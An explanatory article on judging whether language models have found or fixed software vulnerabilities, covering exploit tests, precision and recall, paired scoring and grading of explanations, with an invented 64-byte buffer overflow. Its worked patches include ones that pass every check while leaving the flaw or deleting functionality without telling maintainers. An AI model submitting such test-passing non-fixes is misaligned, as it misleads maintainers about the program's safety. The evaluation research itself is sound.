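# Judging whether a language model has found or fixed a software vulnerability: compilation, tests and reasoning scores

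## Vulnerabilities, patches and the checks applied to them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do damage. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, a glossary from the international effort that catalogues such flaws, lists three things an attack can harm: confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) and availability (the program stops working). A patch is a change to the source code meant to remove the flaw.

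Large language models now look for software vulnerabilities and write patches for them. To measure how well a model does either job, researchers have to decide whether each answer counts as a success. They mostly use a few checks, which papers often call "oracles": whether the patched code compiles, whether the program's tests still pass, whether the known attack still works, and whether the model's explanation matches the real cause. A patch can pass several of these checks and still leave the program open to attack.

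Interest in automating this work comes partly from its volume. The US National Vulnerability Database added 30,927 vulnerabilities in 2023, according to *SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Disclosures in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The monthly count roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026). The researchers found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery.

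The CVE Program gives each vulnerability in its catalogue a unique identifier, a CVE, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-4747 identifies a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. A routine that checks the signatures on incoming network packets copied part of each packet into a fixed-size area of memory without making sure it would fit. FreeBSD (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit this to run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

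A CWE is a category of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of over 900 that the American non-profit MITRE publishes. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The public record of the FreeBSD flaw, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) reproduces, carries the label CWE-121, "stack-based buffer overflow". MITRE's *CWE-787*, the entry for writing outside the bounds of a buffer, lists CWE-121 as a special case of CWE-787, which in turn belongs under the broader CWE-119. All three numbers therefore correctly describe the same bug, which makes it harder to mark a model's answer right or wrong by its CWE.

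### Finding a flaw and repairing it

In detection, a model judges whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability, and usually also where it is and what kind. It gives a label, a line number or an explanation, which a researcher can compare with public records about that code. In repair, the model writes new code, and there is no single right answer to compare it with because two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. Someone therefore has to examine the patch or run the patched program.

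In the FreeBSD case, finding the vulnerability and fixing it were separate jobs. FreeBSD credits the discovery to Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", Anthropic's language model. Mark Johnston, a FreeBSD developer, wrote the patch.

Repair tools often start from what a detection tool has found. Hu and colleagues divide repair into analysing the vulnerability, generating a candidate patch and validating it. They also point out that the lines containing a flaw may not be the ones that need changing. A repair study can involve a good deal of detection. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the source files known to contain the flaw, but the model still had to locate the flaw within those files before it could write a fix.

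A model that repairs code usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it the code and tools, runs the checks and records the score. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe the agent harness, the part that interacts with the model. It gives the model a command line, a way to edit files and sometimes a web browser, and keeps the exchange going until the model signals that it is done or a budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and grades the results, and observes that anyone evaluating "an agent" is evaluating the model and its harness together.

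### A 64-byte buffer and four patches

In an invented example of a bug, a program receives messages that each contain a name. The sender states the name's length, *n*, in a single byte, so *n* can be anything from 0 to 255. The program copies *n* bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory that holds only 64.

```c
int parse_name(const char *data, unsigned char n)
{
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, data, n);       /* copies n bytes, whatever n is */
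    return handle_name(buf, n);
}
```

If the name is longer than 64 bytes, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites adjacent memory. This may crash the program or, as MITRE's entry explains, let an attacker change the address the program returns to when the function ends, and so run code of their choice. The known attack on this program sends a 200-byte name.

An overflow may have no visible effect on a given run, for example when one extra byte lands in unused space. Testers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors as the program runs. LLVM's manual *AddressSanitizer* describes a widely used one, made up of a module that adds checks during compilation and a library that works alongside the running program. On the first bad access, the program prints an error and stops with a non-zero exit code, which a script can read. A program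 built this way typically runs at half its usual speed. A sanitizer can only report an error that happens during the run, so somebody still has to supply an input that triggers it.

Suppose four models each propose a patch.

- Patch A adds `if (n > 64) return -1;` before the copy, so the program refuses any name that would not fit.
- Patch B adds `if (n == 200) return -1;` and refuses only the length in the known attack.
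- Patch C puts `return 0;` on the first line of the function, which then ends before parsing anything.
- Patch D returns the code unchanged. This is a no-op patch.

The code then goes through three checks. The first is whether it compiles. The second is the functional tests, also called regression tests, which are the project's existing tests of normal behaviour. They send names of 5 and 20 bytes and compare each result with the correct one. The third is the exploit test, which sends the 200-byte name to a build with the sanitizer switched on.

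| Patch | Compiles | Functional tests (5 and 20 bytes) | Exploit test (200 bytes) | What is true of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rejects any length above 64 | yes | pass | pass | flaw gone, valid names still work |
| B: rejects only 200 | yes | pass | pass | still overflows at 199 |
| C: returns before parsing | yes | fail | pass | no overflow, but no names either |
| D: changes nothing | yes | pass | fail | exactly as vulnerable as before |

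All four compile, as expected, since the original code did too. The functional tests catch C but not D, because the original program already handled ordinary names correctly. Only the exploit test catches D, and only if the tester has first confirmed that the attack succeeds on the original program. If the attack script were broken, D would pass every check. Wang and colleagues guard against this by running the attack on the original and patched programs in two environments that are identical except for the patch.

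The exploit test must also avoid failing good patches. Patch A rejects the 200-byte name, and a program that rejects its input may well exit with an error code. A script that treated every error code as a crash would fail the only good patch in the table. Le and colleagues wrote their scripts to report failure only when the crash caused by the vulnerability occurs.

Patches A and B get the same result on every check in the table, but B leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker can trigger it by sending 199 bytes. B is therefore a false pass, meaning a patch that passes every check applied to it but still leaves the flaw or breaks the program.

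Nobody would merge B after reading it, because the number 200 makes it obvious that the fix is incomplete. Real incomplete fixes are harder to spot, and people write them too. Wang and colleagues mention a fix to PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, that proved incomplete and needed a second CVE.

The FreeBSD patch shows how easily this can happen. In *rpcsec_gss*, the log entry for the change, Johnston (2026) explains that the incoming field could be up to 400 bytes long, much more than the space available. The fix is a length check much like patch A, but Johnston set the limit eight units below the size of the buffer because the routine writes some header fields there before it copies the sender's data. A patch that compared the length with the size of the whole buffer would have stopped a 400-byte attack but left an overflow for lengths just under that size. The routine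 also existed in both the kernel and a library for ordinary programs, and Johnston had to change both copies. An exploit test aimed at the kernel would not have checked the library.

### Two requirements, and the few inputs that test them

A repair must remove the flaw and keep the program's intended behaviour. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) defines automated repair by the same two aims. Patches B and D fail to remove the flaw, and C discards the behaviour. C's approach can be legitimate, since the remedy for a vulnerability may sometimes be to remove the affected function altogether, according to the *Vulnerabilities* page (2022) from NIST, the US standards agency. But that decision belongs to the program's maintainers, and a model that makes it without telling them has not done what they asked.

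The tests cover only three of the parser's 256 possible lengths. The program should accept 65 of these lengths (0 to 64) and reject the other 191 (65 to 255). The exploit test tries one of the 191, and patch B handles that one correctly and the other 190 wrongly. The functional tests try two of the 65, so they can also miss a bad patch. If patch A's limit were lowered from 64 to 32, for example, the patch would still compile, accept the test names of 5 and 20 bytes, and reject the attack, but it would also reject every valid name from 33 to 64 bytes.

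When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of how the repaired code should behave, and Le and colleagues run these tests as a further check. For the parser, such a test might check that the program accepts 64 bytes and refuses 65. B would fail this test, as would the patch that stops at 32. A patch that refused only inputs of 65 and 200 bytes would still pass.

A tester could try all 256 lengths with this parser. Real programs have far too many inputs for that, and the same faulty code may be reachable in several ways. Patches are usually checked by replaying the attack and rerunning the tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that a patch may pass both checks while the defect stays reachable by another path. Compilation checks less than either, because it does not run the program.

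### Plausible patches and correct ones

Before language models wrote patches, researchers in automated program repair, which tries to fix bugs of every kind by machine, already called a patch *plausible* if it passed the tests and *correct* if it really fixed the program. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use plausibility to mean that a patch passes a particular test suite, while correctness covers everything the program is supposed to do. Hu and colleagues use "plausible" in nearly the same sense for a vulnerability patch that has passed a security check which may not have been thorough enough.

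A patch can pass the tests without being correct. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of GenProg, a well-known repair system that changed programs more or less at random and kept the changes that passed the tests. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2.

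Part of the shortfall came from the tests. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the tests checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, not what it printed. Patch C would pass such a test because it does nothing and returns 0.

C is typical of what GenProg produced. Of its 110 patches that were actually plausible, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, either by removing a line or block of code or by inserting a `return` or `exit`. Some patches from GenProg and the two similar systems in the study introduced new buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

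They then reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, this time with repaired test scripts and extra tests that exposed each bad patch. It produced no patches. GenProg was a blind search, so these figures don't indicate how often a language model gets a patch wrong, but the rerun shows how much a reported success can depend on the available tests. Patch B, for example, is plausible only while the 200-byte attack is the only one tested, and it would fail a test with a 199-byte attack.

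## Scoring whether a model has found a vulnerability

The simplest detection test gives a model one function at a time and asks whether it is vulnerable. The researcher already has an answer for each function, usually from public vulnerability records, and compares the two. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe function that the model flags as vulnerable. Studies report some or all of four measures:

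- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.
- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

Precision depends on the test set as well as the model, because every extra safe function is another chance for a false alarm. In many test sets, half the functions are vulnerable, while in real code the share is much smaller.

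Suppose a detector reaches 62% precision and 62% recall on 1,000 functions, 500 of them vulnerable. It catches 310 of the 500. Those 310 are 62% of everything it flagged, so it must have flagged 500 functions in all, including 190 safe ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 38% (190 out of 500). If someone then runs the same detector on 1,000 functions of which only 10 are vulnerable, it still catches 62% of the flaws and still flags 38% of the safe code:

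| | 500 of 1,000 vulnerable | 10 of 1,000 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 310 | 6 |
| Safe functions flagged | 190 | 376 |
| Total alarms | 500 | 382 |
| Recall | 62% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% |
| Precision | 62% | 1.6% |
| F1 | 62% | 3% |

A programmer would have to check 382 alarms to find 6 flaws, and would still miss 4 others. Accuracy stays at 62%, so it doesn't reveal this problem, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

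### What SecureMind measured

*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) reported the 62% figure for language models reading the source code of 23 C samples from real projects. This was a small side experiment, and at least one of the flaws dates from 2021, before the training cutoff of any of the models. The main detection experiment was much larger and gave lower scores.

The SecureMind framework collects vulnerable functions and their fixes from six public databases and tests models on them. Wang and colleagues gathered 1,078 samples, half vulnerable and half patched, nearly all in C or C++ and all involving memory errors. Every flaw became public after September 2024, the latest date in any of the models' training data, so that no model could have memorised the answer. They also rewrote each sample in 14 ways, for instance by renaming functions or adding dead code, for a total of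 about 16,000 samples. The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores. The plainest of the 14 prompts asked only whether the code contained a memory-related vulnerability, and the models averaged 32% precision and 31% recall. A coin toss would score 50% on both. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the models flagged about two-thirds of the fixed functions and less than a third of the vulnerable ones. Naming the suspected type of weakness in the prompt raised precision by 5%, and telling the model to act as a security expert added as much as 10% for some models. But Wang and colleagues point out that a programmer scanning unfamiliar code doesn't know which weakness to name, yet the prompt they used to compare the ten models names it.

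The models did best on double frees, where a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Their precision was 65% and their recall 50%, compared with 34% for both on buffer overflows like the one in `parse_name`. Wang and colleagues suggest that a double free follows a recognisable pattern, while an overflow often depends on user input and indirect memory access.

The models' answers sometimes varied between runs. Wang and colleagues sent the same prompt ten times and measured how consistent the answers were, with 1 meaning identical every time. The average was 0.96 even at a temperature of zero, which should remove most of the randomness. In one case, GPT-4o classified a correctly patched double free as vulnerable in one of ten runs.

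Superficial edits also changed the models' verdicts. Renaming functions lowered precision by 5–10%. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a safe program after the researchers renamed its `strcpy` function `vulnerable_strcpy`. Llama-3.3-70B missed a use-after-free (a program using memory it has already released) after they added a blank line. That single case is weak evidence that blank lines matter, though, because the models sometimes changed their answers when the code hadn't changed.

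One of the reported errors looks like a correct answer. The researchers added this line to a sample they had labelled safe:

```c
#define safe_input(buffer, size) gets(buffer)
```

Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the line as a potential buffer overflow, and Wang and colleagues marked the answer wrong. But `gets` reads input of any length into the buffer, regardless of the `size` the programmer supplied. If the program uses `safe_input` anywhere, the model was right and the label is out of date.

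Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that searches source code for known patterns of error without running it. On 76 CVEs from the Linux kernel, GPT-4o detected 41 (54%) and CodeQL detected 6 (8%). These figures measure only recall. The test contained no fixed code, so it could not measure false alarms, and a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 76 out of 76. GPT-4o also had an advantage because its prompt named the type of weakness. The result suggests that a model can notice flaws that CodeQL misses, but it does not show whether checking all the model's alarms would be practical.

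### Judging the vulnerable and fixed versions as a pair

SecureMind's test set contained both vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, but it scored each function separately. Paired scoring gives credit only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. For the parser in the previous section, the model would have to flag the original `parse_name` and clear the version with patch A, which adds the line `if (n > 64) return -1;`. A detector that flags any function containing `memcpy` would flag both versions and receive no credit.

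*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test with a benchmark called PrimeVul, in response to problems in older datasets. The makers of those datasets had typically collected commits that fixed a vulnerability and labelled the changed functions as vulnerable, but a commit may also tidy up functions that had nothing wrong with them. An earlier audit by Croft and colleagues had found that 20–71% of the labels in such datasets were inaccurate, and had also found many duplicates. If copies of the same function appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by remembering it.

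PrimeVul has stricter labels, no duplicates, and test functions newer than the training functions. It is also less balanced. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) reports that it contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, so about 3% are vulnerable. At that rate, the detector in the example above would have a precision of about 5%.

Ding and colleagues trained models on PrimeVul and on BigVul, an older dataset, and found that scores on BigVul greatly overstated what the models could do. The trained models labelled both versions safe in 84–88% of PrimeVul's pairs and labelled both correctly in at most 3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, labelled both correctly in 12.9% of pairs.

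Newer models have not done much better on this test. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave seven models the same prompt on six sets of pairs. They asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. On PrimeVul, the models got 7–18% of pairs right. The table compares four of the models on the largest set, 1,000 sampled C and C++ pairs, with two hypothetical detectors whose answers don't depend on the code.

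| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, but a detector that flags everything would also have the highest F1 while getting no pairs right. Across all the models and sets, F1 closely tracked how often a model flagged both versions in a pair and had almost no relation to how many pairs it got right.

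The coin toss gets more pairs right than most of the models, including 65 of the 68 in the wider study, which added 61 smaller open models. But it also gets just as many pairs backwards, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the pairs a model gets backwards from those it gets right. A detector that flags code at any fixed rate, without reading it, should score zero. Grok 4.3 scores 22 points and Opus 4.8 scores 16, so both are detecting a real difference between the two versions. But 37 of the 68 models had scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most models tended to give both versions the same answer, regardless of what the patch had changed.

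Part of the difficulty comes from the test itself, because a model that sees only `parse_name` can't tell whether every caller already limits *n* to 64, which would make the function harmless. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that some of their pairs can't be decided from the function alone, and nobody has measured how well people do on them. They also cite a far better result from a system of several agents, which first works out what the code is supposed to do and gets 64% of PrimeVul's test pairs right.

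Some researchers show the model the vulnerable and fixed versions together. *TREAT* (2025) does this with 200 PrimeVul pairs. Comparing the versions may reveal the answer, because fixes usually add code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time, so a rule that always called the shorter version vulnerable would be correct about as often, with no analysis of the code. A programmer looking for unknown flaws has no fixed version to compare with.

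### Requiring a working exploit

An evaluator can ask the model for an attack and run it, instead of comparing the model's verdict with a label. The model then gets no credit for simply flagging every function, and its score depends less on whether the labels are correct.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", which *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) defines as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash. The 200-byte name passed to `parse_name` would qualify. The scoring also discouraged guesswork. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of the competing systems, the organisers multiplied the points a system earned on each challenge by a factor based on how accurate its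 submissions were.

A crash is a poor test for flaws where the program runs normally but does something it should have refused to do. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, gives an example from Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A logged-in user could delete another user's project because the code never checked whether they had permission. The server carried out the request without error, so a sanitizer would have reported nothing.

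BountyBench can still give credit for finding this flaw. It contains 25 real systems and 40 vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for. In its Detect task, an agent gets the code and a running copy of the system and has to write an exploit without being told what is wrong. The agent succeeds if the exploit breaks one of the system's health checks, or if it works on the current version and fails on at least one patched version. In the Lunary case, the evaluation script checks that the project disappears from the unpatched system and survives on the patched one.

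This comparison requires an existing patch. If an agent found a new, unpatched permission flaw in Lunary, its exploit would work on every version, the health checks would pass, and the agent would get no credit. Such a benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can rediscover known flaws.

Missed flaws are also hard to count. An exploit proves that a flaw exists, but a system that finds nothing may have missed flaws or searched a safe program. DARPA avoided this problem by planting 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, the teams found 54 of them, a recall of 77%. That figure combines all the finalists, so no single system's recall could be higher. The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that DARPA had not planted, but recall can't be calculated for those because nobody knows how many there were.

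### Confirmed, rejected and missed findings in 2026

Companies now run models on real software to find unknown flaws. There is no answer key, so people decide afterwards which findings are real. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its Claude models. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, confirming 6,009 and rejecting 367, a precision of 94.2%.

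The 94.2% figure applies only to the sixth of the candidates that the firms had reviewed. Since Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings, the rest may well contain more mistakes. The figure also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a slow but more reliable guide to impact. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them.

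*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, questions how the confirmed share could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% when Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Neither number shows that the findings were false, because a duplicate can be a real bug that the models reported twice, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But the duplicates mean that the models had found fewer separate bugs than the earlier totals suggested, and Anthropic lowered three of those totals in November.

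Maintainers can reach a very different verdict from an outside reviewer. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 reported vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial assessment:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

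The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. Stenberg, who founded curl, thought the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's reviewers could have confirmed many of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities under Anthropic's definition, so the 94% and the 11% don't necessarily conflict.

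The same service sent 372 reports to radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, and its maintainer found no false positives among them. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), each report came with a way to reproduce the problem and an AddressSanitizer log. A reproducible crash shows that a bug is real, but curl's maintainers also asked whether an attacker could plausibly use it.

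None of these figures measures how many flaws the models missed. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days the security company Aisle had found six more flaws that received CVEs. This is Aisle's own account, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

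Running several models on the same code gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. After removing repeats and false positives from 446 findings, Echo had 121 possible issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and 1 by all three. If each model were catching most of the flaws, their lists would overlap far more. Each model found about 48 of the 121 on average, and these lists can't show how many flaws all three missed.

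## Scoring the model's explanation

A model can give the right verdict on a piece of code by luck or for the wrong reason. For example, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) wrote a C function that replaces certain characters in a user's text with longer codes. The function rejects any text of 32 characters or more and sets aside a 129-byte output buffer, enough for four bytes per character. But each ampersand becomes five bytes (`&amp;`), so a text of 26 ampersands overflows the buffer.

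Google's codechat-bison model correctly flagged this function as vulnerable, but its explanation, that the code doesn't check the length of the input, was wrong. A programmer who trusted the explanation might add a second, identical length check and leave the overflow in place. One who noticed the existing check might dismiss the report as a false alarm.

A wrong explanation can also lead to a fix that makes the program worse. The curl report that had its problem backwards included a fix that would have created a vulnerability. For these reasons, some studies grade the explanation as well as the verdict.

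### Two text comparisons, a judge and a vote

One way to grade explanations automatically is to compare each one with a reference explanation of the same flaw. Ullah and colleagues did this in SecLLMHolmes, their set of 228 coding scenarios. Three security experts wrote 100-word references for 48 scenarios and agreed almost perfectly when they compared their work, and one of them then wrote the other 180. GPT-4 condensed each model's answer to 100 words, and three measures compared this summary with the reference. Wang and colleagues used the same measures and cut-offs in SecureMind:

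- ROUGE measures how many words or short phrases two texts share. In its simplest form, if texts of *a* and *b* words have *m* words in common, the score is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*). It runs from 0 to 1 and has to exceed 0.34.
- Cosine similarity compares the texts' subject matter. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The score for vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v*/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 if they point the same way. It has to exceed 0.84.
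- A model judge reads both texts and answers yes or no to whether they give similar reasons.

The explanation counts as correct if it passes at least two of the three.

Suppose the reference for `parse_name`, the function with the 64-byte buffer, is "The function copies n bytes into a buffer of 64 bytes without checking n, so a long name overflows the buffer." One model explains the flaw like this:

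> The function copies 64 bytes into a buffer of n bytes without checking n, so a short name overflows the buffer.

This is backwards. A programmer who acted on it would reject short names and go on accepting the long ones that cause the overflow. But 20 of its 21 words also occur in the reference, so its ROUGE score is 2 × 20/(21 + 21) = 0.95. A second model gets the cause right in its own words:

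> The code passes the sender's length byte to memcpy without checking it. The byte can be as high as 255, and any value above 64 makes memcpy write past the end of buf and corrupt the stack.

Only four of these 26 words match the reference ("the" twice, "of" and "64"), for a score of 2 × 4/(21 + 26) = 0.17. With invented but plausible values for cosine similarity, and a judge that makes no mistakes, the vote goes as follows:

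| Explanation | ROUGE (above 0.34) | Cosine (above 0.84) | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards, in the reference's words | 0.95, pass | 0.97, pass | no | counted as correct |
| Right, in different words | 0.17, fail | 0.81, fail | yes | counted as wrong |

The judge is right both times, but the two text comparisons outvote it. This is a problem because the judge seems to be the most accurate of the three. Ullah and colleagues checked 50 explanations by hand and found that GPT-4 judged 48 of them correctly and ROUGE 43. They also chose the ROUGE cut-off to suit those same 50 explanations, so ROUGE would probably do worse on new ones.

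Ullah and colleagues then calculate a correct reasoning rate:

correct reasoning rate = (right answers with right reasoning) / (right answers that came with any reasoning)

With one prompt, codechat-bison answered 24 of 48 scenarios correctly and gave reasons for 15 of those answers. Fourteen of those reasons were correct, so its correct reasoning rate was 93%, but it gave both a right answer and a right reason in only 14 of the 48 scenarios (29%).

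### What SecureMind found

In SecureMind, reasoning scores generally rose and fell with detection scores, but every model gave some right answers for wrong reasons. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly flagged the code for CVE-2024-4741, a use-after-free in the encryption library OpenSSL, but its explanation was that the program calls a buffer-releasing function twice. The simplified code that Wang and colleagues print calls it once. They attribute the flaw to uncoordinated threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), because one thread can free a buffer while another is still using it. OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all gave that explanation.

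Some step-by-step prompts produced similar reasoning scores even though precision and recall differed by up to 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models focused on the same parts of the code but reached different conclusions. The score may instead depend mostly on which parts of the code an explanation mentions; even the backwards explanation of `parse_name` mentions all the right parts.

The models did worst on uninitialised pointers, where a program uses a memory address it never set. Only 15% of explanations matched the reference. Wang and colleagues say this type of flaw depends on the order in which each program runs its steps, so the explanations differ between programs and cosine similarity falls. If so, the score is low partly because of wording, and the models may have understood these flaws better than it indicates.

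The models' reasoning scores were lowest on assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Wang and colleagues compiled 23 C programs and asked ten models to find the flaws in the resulting assembly. Precision was 20% lower than on the source code, but the reasoning score was only 0.4%. The models gave 230 answers at each compiler setting, so 0.4% is about one correct explanation per setting.

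One of the rejected explanations seems to deserve a better mark. For CVE-2021-32765, o1 reported possible integer overflows in the program's memory allocation functions. Wang and colleagues marked this wrong and describe the flaw as a buffer overflow. But the developers' patch guards against integer overflow by refusing any request whose total size would be too large for the computer to represent. If o1 was analyzing the unpatched program, it found the right kind of mistake, though perhaps in the wrong function.

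### One reference and borrowed cut-offs

A score like this can only be as good as its reference. In the OpenSSL case, the public CVE record describes a function that could free a buffer still in use, for example when only part of an incoming message had arrived. It doesn't attribute the flaw to threads. Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong by either account, but the three models that Wang and colleagues marked correct would fail if the CVE record were the reference.

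SecureMind takes its references from vulnerability databases such as CWE, whose entries can't distinguish between two flaws of the same type. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a function in which two pointers could be null (pointing at nothing) when the program tried to use them. The developers patched one of these flaws. A report about the other would name the right function and the right CWE but miss the flaw the developers patched.

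A very detailed reference causes the opposite problem. In the same function, the null pointer that the developers fixed could crash the program at either of two lines. A model could explain the bug by starting where the pointer became null and working forwards, or by starting at a crash and working backwards. Sun and colleagues point out that a grader who accepts only one of these routes will reject correct explanations.

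The cut-offs are also a weak point. Ullah and colleagues set them for an OpenAI embedding model and 100-word texts written by experts. Wang and colleagues kept the same cut-offs but switched to a Google embedding model and database text. Embedding models differ in how close together they place texts on the same subject, so 0.84 may be strict with one model and lenient with another. ROUGE also depends on length, so a long answer can't score highly against a short reference, even if it contains every word of the reference.

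SecureMind's judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also one of the ten models under test, so some of the explanations it graded were its own. It had a reference to compare the explanations with, and comparing is easier than finding the flaw. A judge that has only the code is more likely to make the same mistake as the model it is grading. Models from different companies can share mistakes. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on the same 1,468 functions, and all six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions.

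### Whether the explanation is the real reason

Even a correct explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Ullah and colleagues call a model's reasoning faithful when correct reasons accompany correct answers, and every model they tested sometimes gave a correct reason and a wrong answer. In one case, Google's chat-bison concluded that code was safe after pointing out that a function blocked semicolons but let through other characters an attacker could use to inject commands.

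This test catches explanations that contradict the verdict, but it can't detect when a model has guessed the verdict and then written a good explanation for it.

Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code provide a partial check on a model's explanation, because a model that flags both versions can't have relied only on the flaw that the patch removed. Hu, Ahir and colleagues examined models' reasoning on 777 such pairs and found exactly the same reasoning errors on both versions in 32% of them. They conclude that the models react to familiar patterns in the code and then invent steps to justify the verdict. This result supports the first claim better than the second, since a model could also misread both versions in the same way without inventing a justification.

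### Grading by experts

A human expert can recognise a correct explanation however the model words it. In the *VADER* benchmark (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), independent security experts therefore graded six models' answers on 174 vulnerabilities from open-source projects, without knowing which model had written each answer. The fix counted for 50% of the mark, the explanation for 20%, and the CWE classification and test plan together for 30%, so an answer with a worthless explanation could still score 80%.

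OpenAI's o3 came first with 54.6%, according to the results page for *VADER*, by Liu and colleagues at AfterQuery. Average marks for explanations ranged from 50% for GPT-4.5 to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few explanations scored near these averages. For five of the six models, at least half the explanations got full marks, and for all six, at least a quarter got zero. Every model scored one to four points higher on explanations than on fixes.

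Expert grading is slow. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which presents a benchmark that tests patches by running them, criticises human review as highly subjective and often inconsistent between graders. It also says that the results of a benchmark like VADER are hard to reproduce.

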